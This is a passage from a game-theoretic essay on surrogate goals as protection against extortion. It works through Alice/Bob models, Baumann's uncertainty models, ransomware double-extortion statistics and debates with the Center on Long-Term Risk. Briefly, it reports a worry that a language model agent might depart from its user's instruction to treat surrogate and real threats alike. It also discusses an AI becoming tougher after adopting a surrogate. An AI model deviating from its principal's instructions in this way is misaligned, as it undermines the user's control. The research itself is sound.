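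Bob can also avoid the loss of credibility if he can carry out one threat without the other. The figure of 55 applies when he carries out both or neither. If the threats are separate, Alice will assign each its own probability. She may still think that he would cast the sphere half the time and kill her only one time in ten. His leverage is then 60 + 10 = 70, compared with 60 from the sphere alone. Adding the death threat hurts him only if it makes the sphere threat less credible, for instance because Alice concludes that a man who makes such wild threats means none of them. In this example, her belief in the sphere threat would have to drop from 50% to about 42% to cancel what the death threat adds. So Bob has an incentive to present the threats as separate, and Alice can count on his lack of credibility only if she has reason to treat them as a package.

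A larger demand needs a more credible threat as well as a more harmful one. The Daily Beast retells Ellsberg's example of a bank teller who hands some money to a robber claiming to have a bomb. When the robber sees that there is more and demands the rest, the teller refuses, because that is too much to hand over to someone he only half believes. The robber has to become more convincing. Bob can likewise become more convincing instead of threatening Alice's life. If he wants a concession of 80 and can convince her that he would carry out seven out of ten refused threats, threatening the sphere alone gives him a leverage of 84. Ellsberg lists several ways to become more convincing, such as binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, or appearing irrational. A target normally wants the threatener to be bad at these, but if Bob wants one particular thing and would otherwise add a threat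 to Alice's life, she is safer if he is good at them, provided that he uses them to threaten the sphere.

Bob might also carry out part of his threat to prove that he is serious, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions as a common trick. He could cast the sphere first and keep the threat to Alice's life in reserve. Once the sphere exists, the surrogate goal no longer protects her, because a second sphere would add nothing under a binary surrogate. If Bob still wants something from her, he has only her life left to threaten. He may therefore end up threatening both goals without having planned to.

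Schelling also describes threats that leave the final outcome partly to chance. Such a threat can put Alice's life in danger even if Bob never says that he will kill her. Schelling argues that a country that starts a limited war threatens its enemy with the direct harm from that war and also with a higher risk of all-out war. The enemy can believe in that risk even if neither side would choose the larger war. Similarly, robbers who threaten merchants with a toy gun while carrying loaded rifles needn't claim that they would shoot anyone. The merchants know that a scuffle could end in deaths, and this adds to the pressure on them. Designers of surrogate goals should therefore consider what carrying out the surrogate threat would put at risk, as well as what the threatener is likely to say.

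### When Bob wants the harm for its own sake

The model assumes that Alice's death only makes Bob worse off. If her death also brings him something he wants, he becomes more willing to carry out that threat, and the sphere becomes a poor substitute. Baumann's knock-out punch is an example, since it stops the victim from fighting back and a tap on the chest wouldn't.

Suppose Alice is Bob's competitor and he would gain 20 from her disappearance. Killing her then costs him a net 10 instead of 30, so it causes her 10 units of disvalue per unit of cost to him, about twice as much as the sphere. She also has better grounds to believe his threat. If she thinks he would carry out eight out of ten refused death threats, the leverage of a death threat alone rises to 80, and Bob no longer needs the sphere for any demand below that. If her death is worth more than 30 to him, he gains by killing her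 whether or not he has demanded anything. A surrogate goal can't deflect that harm, just as it can't deflect price cuts that a rival was going to make anyway.

*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) describes a real system in which a threatener may be paid for doing the harm. The operators of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, put down a deposit, and the network confiscates part of it if they break certain rules, a penalty called slashing. An attacker who has stolen an operator's key can threaten to trigger slashing. The network rewards whoever reports a violation, and the attacker may be able to collect that reward, which could offset the cost of the attack. If the reward exceeds the cost, the operator has good reason to take the threat seriously. A surrogate goal without a similar reward would be a less attractive target, even if the operator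 cared about it more than about the deposit.

In principle, Alice could attach the side effect to the surrogate. Similarly, the person who hates being tapped on the chest could commit to lying still for ten minutes after a tap. He would still lose the fight, but he wouldn't lose any teeth. Bob wants Alice out of the market, so she would have to promise to close her business if he cast the sphere, and make that promise credible. Carrying out the surrogate threat would then hurt her by her original goals, though less than dying would. The more side effects she copied, the greater this harm would be.

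### When other people share the original goal

Bob may also add Alice's life to his threat because other people would pay to save her. Adding her three relatives to the model shows how much this matters.

Suppose each of the four family members disvalues Alice's death at 100, and each has a separate surrogate goal with a weight of 120 that Bob would lose 25 by violating. If he threatens Alice's surrogate, he has leverage of 60 over one person. If he threatens her life, he has leverage of 50 over each of four people, or 200 in total, and would lose only 30 by carrying out the threat. To get as much from surrogates, he would have to threaten all four, and would lose 100 by carrying out those threats if the family refused. So Bob has a strong reason to threaten Alice's life by itself. If he has already threatened her surrogate, adding her life raises the most he could gain from 60 to 260.

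If the family shares a single surrogate, one sphere gives Bob leverage of 60 over each person, or 240 in total, for a cost of 25. This is better for him than threatening Alice's life, and the family is back in the position Alice was in when she was alone. It is no better off than she was, because threatening both would still raise the leverage over each person from 60 to 110.

Collecting from four people is harder than these totals suggest. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that when a threatener extorts several people with the same values at once, each has a reason to refuse and hope the others pay. Each also has to worry that he will pay and the threatener will carry out the threat anyway because somebody else refused. If Bob kills Alice because one brother didn't pay, he also harms the brothers who did. With four separate surrogates, he can violate only the surrogate of the brother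 who refused. Free-riding therefore gives him some reason to prefer separate surrogates.

Shared values may also lead people to retaliate together. The post includes retaliation in the threatener's costs. If carrying out a threat would cost him $500, and the target is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of his money, his total cost is $2,500. Relatives who would avenge Alice's death but wouldn't retaliate over a sphere similarly increase what Bob would lose by killing her. Here too, Bob suffers this loss only if he carries out the threat, so its main effect is to make the death threat less believable.

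A simple version of Baumann's remedy, the mapping that preserves distances between goals, might have everyone agree on a list that pairs each person's life with a sphere of a particular size, such as 42.82 cm for Alice and 43.15 cm for her neighbour. Each person would then care about the spheres in the same proportions as they care about the lives. Alice's sister would care a great deal about Alice's sphere, while the neighbour would care a little about it and a great deal about his own. A threat against Alice's sphere would then put pressure on the same people as a threat against her life, in similar proportions, and would tempt the same people to free-ride or retaliate.

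Coordination is still a problem. People who want different surrogates can pick long sequences of random numbers without talking to each other, but the list works fully only if everybody uses it. If two of the three relatives join Alice and the third doesn't, Bob can still reach one more person by threatening Alice's life than by threatening her sphere.

Additional threateners may also push Bob toward larger threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a *threat auction*, in which several extortionists threaten the same person and each tries to outdo the last. Once one of them has threatened the sphere, a rival who wants Alice's attention has to threaten something worse. But the post tentatively concludes that such auctions wouldn't work very well, because Alice can't satisfy everybody, she would lose more by giving in, and a policy of never giving in would become more attractive.

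### A comparison with ransomware

Criminals who extort companies have moved from single to combined threats within the last decade. Ransomware attackers use malicious software to encrypt a victim's files, then demand payment for the key. In *double extortion*, they also copy the files and threaten to publish them. The comparison with surrogate goals is limited because the victims chose no surrogate goal and both harms are real. Attackers also have a stronger incentive to combine threats than Bob has in the model, because they need to break into the network only once to make both.

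Comparitech's *Double Extortion Ransomware* dates the first published case of double extortion to late 2019, when the group Maze attacked Allied Universal, an American security company. Maze demanded 300 bitcoin. When the company refused, Maze raised the demand by 50% and threatened to use the company's stolen identity in a spam campaign. According to ITPro's *The rise of double extortion ransomware*, Maze and another early adopter, REvil, showed that combining encryption with leaks could make money, and new groups then entered the market.

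Backups help to explain the change. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues point out in *Ransomware Economics* that a company that can restore its own files has little reason to buy a key, but a threat to publish the files works even if it has backups. They studied attacks between 2019 and 2022 that were reported to the Dutch police or handled by an incident response company. Of the victims with fully recoverable backups, 11% paid, compared with 27% of those with no backups. In terms of the model, backups lowered the disvalue of the original threat until its leverage no longer covered the demand, and the attackers added another threat. Bob is in the same position when he demands more than a binary surrogate can support.

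The Dutch records also show what victims paid. Of the 88 victims whose data the attackers had demonstrably stolen, 40% paid, and they paid €1.23 million on average. Of the 332 without confirmed theft, 25% paid, and their average was €89,407. Much of this gap reflects differences between the victims. When Meurs and colleagues controlled for factors such as revenue, insurance, backups and the use of an incident response company, theft had no significant effect on whether a victim paid. Among those who did pay, it went with a ransom 4.4 times as large. (The abstract of the same paper gives 5.5.)

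In the model, a threatener who can adjust his demand uses the extra leverage of a larger threat to ask for more. This may explain why a larger threat brings in more money without persuading more people to pay. Alice pays in either case, but the amount rises from nearly 60 when Bob threatens the sphere to nearly 110 when he threatens both. Ransomware groups can also adjust their demands. Meurs and colleagues describe how these groups look up a victim's revenue and negotiate the price.

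This evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Attackers may steal data mainly from companies with sensitive files, which would have paid more anyway, and controlling for revenue doesn't remove this difference. The records also classify cases by whether attackers actually took data, not by whether they threatened to publish it. Meurs and colleagues note that many groups claim to have stolen data but most of them haven't. Some of the 332 victims without confirmed theft may therefore also have faced a combined threat in which the threat to publish was a bluff.

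*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a negotiation that shows such a bluff. A group called Akira first told its victim that it was preparing a list of the data it had taken. It later admitted that it had taken none, and asked for $1 million to decrypt the files. Such bluffs are possible because victims often can't tell what has left their network (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*). Attackers also find it hard to judge what the stolen files are worth to the victim. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang et al., 2025) summarises a model in which both sides are uncertain, and attackers who don't know the value of the data can expect to earn less and therefore demand less.

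The 2025 study uses the same Dutch cases to follow negotiations step by step and adds 237 negotiation transcripts from around the world. In the Dutch cases, attackers who had stolen data were more likely to open negotiations and gave smaller discounts. Theft again had no significant effect on whether the victim paid, and 24.7% of victims paid overall. Meurs and colleagues also cite a professional negotiator's figures, in which the average payment rose from about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Double extortion spread during those years, but attackers also turned to richer victims and learned to bargain, so the rise can't be attributed to the second threat alone.

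Ransomware groups often keep the two threats separate when negotiating. *Ransomware Economics* reports that some let the victim pay for the key, for a promise not to publish the data, or for both. Bob would do the same if he wanted Alice to judge each threat by itself, so that her doubts about one didn't spread to the other. Carrying out the second threat may also be profitable, since criminals can sell stolen data to competitors or other attackers. A ransomware group's combined threat is therefore probably more believable than Bob's, since he would gain nothing by killing Alice and might go to prison for it.

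A combined threat also requires the victim to believe two promises. Schelling observes that a threat of destruction may work only with an implicit promise to hold back if the other side complies. A ransomware victim can test a decryption key but cannot check that the attackers have deleted their copy of the data. Even so, broken promises seem to have been fairly rare in the Dutch cases. Of the 119 victims who paid, at least nine faced a further demand, and none of those demands concerned data the attackers had kept.

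Ransomware groups don't always combine threats, even though a single break-in gives them access to everything. Investigators could not confirm any theft in about four fifths of the Dutch cases for which the records cover both theft and payment. Some of those attacks took place before double extortion had spread, but the 2025 study also describes a market with two parts. In one, attackers use largely automated methods against victims from whom they expect little, ask for a small fixed sum and don't negotiate. In the other, they invest time in a richer victim and start with a high demand. Encryption is enough for a ransom of a few hundred euros, whereas stealing and sorting through data takes extra work before the victim has paid anything. Schelling expected that kind of burden to keep threats small.

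## Allowing for doubt about which goal the target cares about

So far we have assumed that Bob knows how much Alice cares about each goal, and that Alice knows what each threat would cost him. In 2019, Baumann wrote two short models that each drop one of these assumptions. In one, only Bob knows his costs, and in the other, he has to estimate how vulnerable each goal is. Both models let him threaten only one goal, so we have to extend them to show when doubt leads him to threaten both.

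### When only Bob knows his costs

Baumann starts with a game of two moves. Alice either gives in, which transfers *R* from her to Bob, or refuses. If she refuses, Bob can carry out his threat, which lowers her payoff by *T* and his own by *C*, or he can do nothing, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. If Alice knows that *C* is positive, she should refuse, because Bob would be worse off if he carried out the threat.

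The threat becomes credible once Alice thinks Bob might gain by carrying it out, for instance because he wants a reputation for keeping his word. Baumann therefore replaces −*C* with *θ*, a payoff that only Bob knows. Bob carries out the threat if *θ* is at least zero, and Alice gives in if the demand is smaller than the leverage, *P*(*θ* ≥ 0) × *T*.

Now suppose Alice has a surrogate goal and Bob fully believes in it. His payoff is *θ*O from violating her original goal and *θ*S from violating the surrogate, and he threatens the surrogate if *θ*S is larger. Let *p* be the probability that he carries out his threat. Without the surrogate, Alice expects to lose *p* × *T*. With it, she faces that loss only when Bob prefers the original goal, so by her original standards she gains

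*p* × *T* × *P*(*θ*S > *θ*O)

In return, she has to concede more. Baumann measures this with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Without a deal, Alice expects −*αT* and Bob expects −*αC*, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how credible the threat is. If she pays *R*, she gains *αT* − *R* and he gains *αC* + *R*. The product is largest when

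*R* = *α*(*T* − *C*) ÷ 2

Alice therefore pays more when the threat costs Bob less. If *T* is 100, *C* is 30 and *α* is 0.5, she pays 17.5. If he can threaten a surrogate that costs him only 20 to violate, she pays 20. The increase is always half of *α* times the difference between Bob's two payoffs, so on average it comes to

*α* × *E*[(*θ*S − *θ*O)⁺] ÷ 2

Here *E* stands for the average, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. When the difference is negative, Bob ignores the surrogate and Alice pays what she would have paid anyway. Baumann concedes that other assumptions about what happens without a deal are possible, and he cares more about the general pattern than the exact constant.

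### How much deflection is worth paying for

In Baumann's example, the two payoffs are independent and follow bell curves, and *μ* is the surrogate's average advantage for Bob. Baumann's formulas give the following figures.

| *μ* | Share of threats deflected | Average extra concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28*α* |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60*α* |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03*α* |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50*α* |

Alice concedes something extra even when *μ* is 0, because Bob uses the surrogate whenever it suits him better. Raising *μ* from 0 to 1 deflects another 26% of threats and adds 0.32*α* to her concession, while raising it from 2 to 3 deflects only another 6% and adds 0.48*α*. Baumann concludes that Alice can't make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still expect Bob to choose the surrogate with high probability.

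How much she should concede depends on how bad the original threat is. Suppose *p* equals *α*. If *T* equals the standard deviation of Bob's payoffs, the best value of *μ* is about 0.2, so she should concede almost nothing beyond neutrality. If *T* is ten times as large, the best value is about 2.7. A surrogate goal that guards against a catastrophe should therefore be clearly more attractive to threaten than the original goal.

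However, the formula overstates the gain, because it applies the same *p* whichever goal Bob prefers. Under the model's rule, he carries out a threat against Alice's life only if *θ*O is at least zero. In those cases, he has an unusually strong reason to kill her and is least likely to switch to the surrogate.

This makes a large difference if Bob rarely carries out threats. Baumann sets the average of *θ*O to 0 for convenience but says it would more realistically be negative. If it is −2, Bob would carry out about 2% of the threats Alice refuses when she has no surrogate. A surrogate with the same average deflects half of his threats but prevents only about 1% of the deaths from refused threats. A surrogate whose average is higher by 2 deflects 92% of his threats and prevents about 36% of those deaths.

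Matching the two payoffs closely helps here, because anything that makes Bob unusually willing to kill Alice then usually makes him more willing to cast the sphere too. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal averages, the surrogate prevents about 29% of the deaths instead of 1%.

### When Bob has to estimate Alice's vulnerability

Baumann's other model assumes that Bob is unsure how vulnerable each goal is, and that both sides know how unsure he is. Call his estimates *X*O for the original goal and *X*S for the surrogate, and let *B*(*x*) be what he gains by threatening a goal with vulnerability *x*. He threatens the surrogate only if

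*E*[*B*(*X*S)] > *E*[*B*(*X*O)]

Making the surrogate more vulnerable on average is enough only for some kinds of threatener. Suppose Bob is certain that Alice's life has a vulnerability of 100. He thinks the sphere has a 70% chance of a vulnerability of 150 and a 30% chance of zero, which averages 105. If his gain is proportional to vulnerability, he threatens the sphere. If his gain rises with the square root of vulnerability, he expects to gain 0.7 × 12.2 = 8.6 from threatening the sphere and 10 from threatening her life, so he threatens her life. Alice would have to raise the 150 to more than 204 to change his mind.

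Giving the surrogate more weight doesn't help if Bob wants one particular thing and any vulnerability above 80 is enough to get it. Threatening her life then always works, while threatening the sphere works 70% of the time, no matter how much weight a genuine surrogate would have. Baumann states more generally that as long as the surrogate might turn out less vulnerable than the original goal, there is some increasing function *B* for which Bob prefers to threaten the original.

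He also works through a case where vulnerability is the product of many independent factors, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose Bob knows that the original goal's vulnerability is 100, but is unsure of the surrogate goal's vulnerability, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. Baumann's formulas imply that the surrogate's average vulnerability must exceed 128 if Bob's gain rises with the square root of vulnerability, and 272 if his gain is 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is vulnerability. The second function describes a threatener for whom picking someone almost invulnerable would be disastrous, and who gains little from high vulnerability. With that function, raising the standard deviation to 1.5 raises the required average to about 950. A threatener who likes gambling is easier to deflect. If Bob's gain rises with the square of vulnerability and the standard deviation is 1,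 an average of 61 is enough.

Baumann thinks Alice can mainly influence the average, because the variance describes how unsure Bob is. If she can't reduce his doubt, she has to compensate with a higher average, which gives him more bargaining power. Baumann adds that real situations may not involve the kinds of *B* for which this puts her at such a disadvantage.

### Hedging with a combined threat

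If Bob can threaten both goals, he doesn't have to guess which one Alice cares about. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that her surrogate goal is genuine and that she ignores threats against her life, perhaps to steer threats towards the surrogate. He thinks there is a 30% chance that she is only pretending to have the surrogate goal, in which case only threats against her life work. His demand is small enough that Alice would give in to either threat if she responds to that kind of threat at all.

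| What Bob threatens | Surrogate genuine (70%) | Surrogate a pretence (30%) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sphere | Works | Fails | 70% |
| Her life | Fails | Works | 30% |
| Both | Works | Works | 100% |

Bob adds a threat against Alice's life to the surrogate threat because she might only be pretending to care about the surrogate goal. Under full information he added it to raise the stakes, but here the surrogate threat alone would be big enough if he were sure she cared. Making the surrogate's disvalue larger or unbounded would not remove the motive that comes from his doubt, because a pretender doesn't care about even the largest sphere.

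Suppose, as before, that Bob would lose 25 by carrying out the sphere threat and 30 by killing Alice, and that he carries out half of the threats she refuses. If what he demands is worth 40 to him, he can expect 24.25 from the sphere threat, 1.5 from the death threat and 40 from the combined threat. Nobody dies in this example, because Alice never refuses the combined threat. But if one threat in ten failed for an unrelated reason, one combined threat in twenty would end with Alice dead.

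Alice doesn't have to remove all of Bob's doubt about whether she cares about the surrogate goal. Suppose Bob has to spend 10 on visible preparations before she believes he could kill her. He then leaves her life out of the threat if he thinks the chance that she is pretending is below about 19%. If he didn't have to spend anything first, even a small doubt would make him threaten her life as well.

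Bob might also make the threats one after the other, starting with the sphere. If a genuine Alice always gave in, only a pretender would ever hear the second threat. If a genuine Alice refused one time in ten, then after a refusal, Bob would think there was an 81% chance she was pretending. He would then threaten her life, despite a 19% chance that she was genuine. This is still safer for a genuine Alice than a combined threat from the start, because she faces a death threat only after refusing.

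Bob's choice of threat depends on whether Alice ignores threats against her life. If she still responds to them, as she does in Baumann's version, such a threat works whether or not her surrogate goal is genuine, so if Bob doubts that it is, he can threaten only her life.

Alice could instead compensate Bob for the risk that the surrogate is fake. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a way to do this. Alice picks a cost ratio, such as 1.2. She responds to a surrogate threat that would cost Bob $100 to carry out exactly as she would to a threat against her original goal that would cost him $120. Bob therefore saves money whenever he has to carry out a surrogate threat.

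This works badly when threats usually succeed, because Bob then rarely has to carry them out and saves little. Suppose Alice still responds to threats against her life, and gives in nine times out of ten to any threat that matters to her. If Bob threatens her life to get something worth 40, he can expect 36 − 1.5 = 34.5. He could expect at most 36 from threatening the surrogate, even if he lost nothing by carrying out the threat, and a chance of about 4% that Alice was only pretending to care about the surrogate would cancel that advantage. If she gave in only half the time, a surrogate he could violate without loss would compensate him for up to a 37.5% chance that she was pretending.

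### Why Bob has reason to doubt

Much of Bob's doubt comes from the tension Baumann described between credibility and non-interference. If Bob starts out thinking that a genuine Alice and a pretender are equally likely, and the two would behave identically for ten years, he will still think so after ten years. A dormant surrogate goal makes the problem worse because it has no effect until somebody makes a threat.

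If Alice pays to prevent spheres, and Bob thinks a pretender would do the same only one time in five, his confidence that her surrogate goal is genuine rises from 50% to 83%. But a pretender has more to gain from convincing him. Suppose Bob demands 40, Alice gives in nine times out of ten, and he carries out half of the threats she refuses. Her death counts for 100. Without a surrogate, she loses an average of 41 per threat, 36 through concessions and 5 through the risk of death. A genuine surrogate that Bob believes in saves her the 5. A pretence that he believes in saves her all 41, because she can refuse every sphere threat without losing anything. So if the expense would be worthwhile for someone deciding whether to adopt a genuine surrogate, it would also be worthwhile for a pretender, unless it costs the pretender much more. Only in that case can Bob use it to tell the two apart.

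Giving in to a sphere threat is more convincing, because a pretender who gave in would lose what she was trying to keep. But Bob gets this evidence only after someone has successfully extorted Alice, and her giving in encourages others to try.

Threateners also often judge a target by what people in general care about. In Baumann's example of the punch and the tap on the chest, your opponent expects the punch to work because all humans dislike being punched, and has little reason to believe you if you say you would mind the tap more. Baumann concludes that in such cases one person can't introduce a surrogate goal alone. All or much of the population would have to endorse the surrogate and react accordingly. He suggests that this may partly explain why we rarely see surrogate goals in practice.

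The more common genuine surrogates are, the more believable a claim to have one becomes, as an invented example shows. Suppose everyone with a genuine surrogate announces it, and 5% of everyone else falsely claims to have one. If 2% of the population has a genuine surrogate, only 29% of the claims are true, but if half the population has one, 95% are. Once nearly 18% of the population has one, Bob's doubt falls below 19%, the level at which he stopped hedging. A company that puts the same surrogate into every copy of an AI system could reach such a level far more easily than a group of travellers could, if threateners can recognise the system.

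Even if Bob trusts Alice's intentions, he may doubt that her AI agent will do what she wants. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a language model might be less likely to give in to a threat it can identify as surrogate, because carrying out that threat would do the user no real harm. Bob would then have reason to threaten Alice's original goal, even though she had honestly told her agent to treat the two threats alike.

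### Whether targets would become tougher

Bob may also doubt that Alice will stay as willing to give in as before. Vojta Kovařík raised this objection in a 2021 report. If people know that refused threats will only produce harmless spheres, they have a reason to choose agents that refuse more often. Threateners who expect this may prefer to keep threatening what people originally cared about.

The figures above can illustrate this. Alice chooses between her usual agent, which refuses one threat in ten, and a tougher one, which refuses half. Both agents treat threats against the sphere the same way as threats against her life. The table gives the average result per threat, with Alice's results measured by her original goal.

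| Alice's agent | Bob threatens the sphere | Bob threatens her life |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one in ten | Alice −36, Bob 34.75 | Alice −41, Bob 34.5 |
| Refuses half | Alice −20, Bob 13.75 | Alice −45, Bob 12.5 |

Bob does slightly better by threatening the sphere, whichever agent he meets. But if Alice expects him to threaten the sphere, she prefers the tougher agent, and he gets 13.75. If he commits in advance to threatening only her life, the tougher agent becomes too dangerous for her, so she keeps her usual agent and he gets 34.5. He therefore has a reason to refuse to threaten surrogates. Both would be better off if Alice kept her usual agent and Bob threatened the sphere, but he would gain only 0.25, so the risk isn't worth taking if he thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that she will switch to the tougher agent.

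Kovařík adds that nobody needs to plan this. Someone might choose a more aggressive agent without realising why, or the owners of aggressive agents might do better and displace the others. He expects such pressures where many people and institutions use AI systems that interact repeatedly. Bob would find it hard to detect the change, because he would have to know how often Alice's agent would have refused if nobody had thought of surrogate goals.

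Oesterheld accepted that surrogate goals depend on this assumption, and said that he and Baumann already knew this. In a comment that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, he imagines putting an AI in charge of his resources in twenty years. He agrees it would be a problem if knowing that surrogate goals would protect him changed his other decisions before then, such as how to train his AI systems.

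But Oesterheld thinks it is easy to find situations where this doesn't happen. If an agent modifies itself immediately, its new goals guide all its later decisions, including how tough to be. Or Alice and Bob could send lawyers to negotiate and commit by contract to pay them according to the surrogate version of the game. Alice's lawyer would then lose money if Bob cast the sphere, so he would have a reason to ignore her if she begged him never to give in. Oesterheld admits Alice might hire a more aggressive lawyer to begin with, but he doubts she could easily tell how aggressive each lawyer is.

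Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the point is for the target to commit not to become tougher. In his view, if an AI system would agree to a surrogate goal and then modify itself to resist more, that is a reason not to build it. He also thought an institution could earn a reputation for keeping its commitment, so that threateners would use harmless threats against it and real ones against others.

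Shah and Kovařík distinguished two commitments. Alice can promise to respond to surrogate threats exactly as she responds to threats against her original goal. The tougher agent in the table keeps that promise, because it refuses half of both. She can also promise to refuse only as often as she would have if surrogate threats didn't exist. Shah argued that Bob should switch to the surrogate only in return for this second, stronger promise, and Kovařík agreed. But Kovařík didn't see how anyone could make it, because a world without surrogate threats might have developed so differently that nobody could say what Alice would have done there. He thought such a promise was more realistic for a very powerful AI system.

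The Center on Long-Term Risk now treats this as an open research problem and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they have insurance. It distinguishes two conditions that an agent's bargaining might need to meet. *Participation independence* means that the agent demands as much as it would have if the other side had not taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it demands as much as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. For example, an agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't. This agent meets participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

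The same difference applies to how often a target refuses. If Alice chooses the tougher agent because she expects threats against the sphere, she satisfies participation independence, since the agent refuses half of all threats whatever Bob does. But she violates foreknowledge independence, because she would have kept her usual agent if she had known Bob would threaten her life. The center hasn't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

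If it is, Alice should probably adopt the surrogate goal before she decides how tough to be. An agent that already hates spheres has something to lose when it refuses, so it has no reason to become tougher because the threats concern spheres. If Alice decides first, she does not yet care about spheres when she chooses. The center wants to find out whether giving an AI system a surrogate goal and then delegating all the bargaining to it would be enough to reassure threateners. They would then only have to verify the system's goals, instead of working out what it would have done in a world without surrogate goals.

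## Setting how the surrogate's disvalue grows

If Alice's surrogate goal is binary, a threat against it can only support demands up to a certain size. To demand more, Bob has to threaten her original goal too, even if he has no doubt that the surrogate goal is genuine. Baumann suggests that it might be safer to choose a surrogate goal whose disvalue is continuous and unbounded, for instance one that depends on the size of the sphere. A threatener could then raise the stakes by making a bigger sphere and wouldn't need to threaten death as well. Baumann doesn't discuss the resources needed to make a bigger sphere, and the argument depends heavily on them.

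### Small threats and large ones

Continuity and the lack of a ceiling protect Alice against different threats. In the earlier invented example, killing her would lower her utility by 100 and Bob's by 30, and she expects him to carry out half of the threats she refuses. Suppose he could also break her arm, which would lower her utility by 20 and his by 6.

If Bob wants a concession worth just under 10 to Alice, he needs to threaten 20 units of disvalue. A binary sphere worth 120 would cost him 25, so he threatens her arm instead. If the surrogate were continuous and cost him 0.25 per unit, he could threaten a small sphere for 5 and leave her arm alone. Continuity therefore helps when Bob wants little. (He could also threaten a one-in-six chance of making the binary sphere, but Alice would have to trust his die.)

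If the surrogate's disvalue has no ceiling, Bob can support large demands with the surrogate alone. But the disvalue may still grow in steps. Suppose every sphere of the standard size adds another 120 units, however many he makes. If he needs 240 units, he threatens to make two spheres, at a cost of 50. If he needs 130, two spheres still cost 50, but one sphere and a broken arm give him 140 for 31, so he includes her arm in the threat. If the disvalue instead rises smoothly but stops at 120, Bob can use the surrogate alone for any threat up to 120 units, but above that he has to include her original goal.

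### The price of the next unit

Suppose Bob wants a concession worth just under 100 to Alice, so he needs to threaten 200 units of disvalue. We leave her arm out for now. The table compares three surrogates, where *y* is the number of units the sphere supplies.

| Surrogate | Cost of 200 units from the sphere alone | Cost if Bob includes her life | What he threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 120 units for 25 | Impossible | 55 | Both |
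| Continuous, 0.25 per unit | 50 | 55 | The sphere |
| Continuous, *y*² ÷ 400 in total | 100 | 55 | Both |

The two continuous surrogates have no ceiling on disvalue, and the first 100 units cost Bob 25 with either one. The second 100 units cost him another 25 with one surrogate and another 75 with the other. He can also get 100 units by killing Alice, which costs 30, so he makes a bigger sphere only when the second 100 units cost 25.

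The same comparison works for any threat. Let *C*(*y*) be what *y* units of surrogate disvalue cost Bob, and suppose he can get *D* units from the original goal for a cost of *K*. If he needs *N* units in total, the surrogate alone is cheaper when

*C*(*N*) < *K* + *C*(*N* − *D*)

or equivalently when

*C*(*N*) − *C*(*N* − *D*) < *K*

The left side is the cost of the last *D* units of surrogate disvalue. At a constant 0.25 per unit, the last 100 units always cost 25, which is less than 30, so Bob never includes Alice's life to reach a total at lower cost. If *y* units cost *y*² ÷ 400 in total, the condition holds only for threats of less than 110 units.

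Bob may be able to divide the harm to Alice's original goal, for example by threatening only a chance of killing her. Each unit of that harm costs him 0.30, so he will prefer to add surrogate disvalue only while each further unit costs him less than that. With the *y*² ÷ 400 surrogate, the next unit costs *y* ÷ 200, which passes 0.30 once the sphere supplies 60 units. Reaching 80 units would cost Bob 16 with the sphere alone, but only 15 with a 60-unit sphere and a one-in-five chance of killing Alice.

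Per unit of disvalue, the surrogate also has to be cheaper than the cheapest way of hurting Alice, which may not be the one she fears most. If breaking her arm, which counts for 20 units, cost Bob only 2, he would be spending 0.10 per unit. A threat of 200 units would then cost him 47 with the broken arm included and 50 with the surrogate alone, so he would threaten to break her arm even though the surrogate is cheaper than killing her.

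This condition conflicts with threatener-neutrality. Alice might try to keep the surrogate neutral by copying the costs of her original goal, so that the first 20 units cost Bob slightly less than 0.10 each and later units slightly less than 0.30. But Bob would then have two sets of units at the lower cost. If he needed 40 units, the sphere alone would cost him almost 8, while a small sphere and a broken arm would cost almost 4. To keep him from combining the two, Alice has to keep the cost of every surrogate unit below 0.10. He can then threaten 120 units for less than 12, whereas the same harm to her original goal would cost him 32. Money burning has the same problem if the agent values burned money by the harm it could have done, because the second $100 of attack advertisements probably hurts less than the first.

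Even when the condition holds, it may not restrain Bob much, because he incurs these losses only when he carries out a threat that Alice has refused. If she refuses one threat in ten, leaving her life out of the 200-unit threat saves him 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 on average, and a small side benefit from killing her could outweigh that.

The surrogate's disvalue can have a ceiling. Suppose everything Alice could hand over is worth 150 units to her. If she thinks Bob would carry out half of the threats she refuses, he never needs to threaten a loss of more than 300 units, so a ceiling of 300 works as well as none. If she thinks he would carry out only one in ten, the ceiling has to be 1,500.

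### Measuring the sphere

Baumann says the disvalue could be a function of the sphere's size. Size could mean diameter or weight, and the two give different results because doubling the diameter of a solid sphere multiplies its weight by eight. A platinum sphere twice as wide as Alice's original would weigh about seven tonnes.

Suppose a sphere of the original size still has a disvalue of 120, and Bob's cost of 25 rises in proportion to the platinum he uses. If disvalue is proportional to weight, a sphere with a disvalue of 200 costs him about 42. Killing Alice and making a sphere with a disvalue of 100 costs about 51, so he threatens only to make the larger sphere. If disvalue is proportional to diameter, the larger sphere costs about 116, while killing her and making the smaller one costs about 44, so he threatens to do both.

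Measuring by diameter also creates a loophole. Bob could use the platinum from one sphere to cast a thousand spheres with a tenth of the diameter. Their diameters would add up to a hundred times the original, so if Alice adds up the disvalue of separate spheres, Bob gets a hundred times as much leverage from the same metal. If she measures by weight, dividing the platinum makes no difference. In general, disvalue should be proportional to whatever the threatener has to use up.

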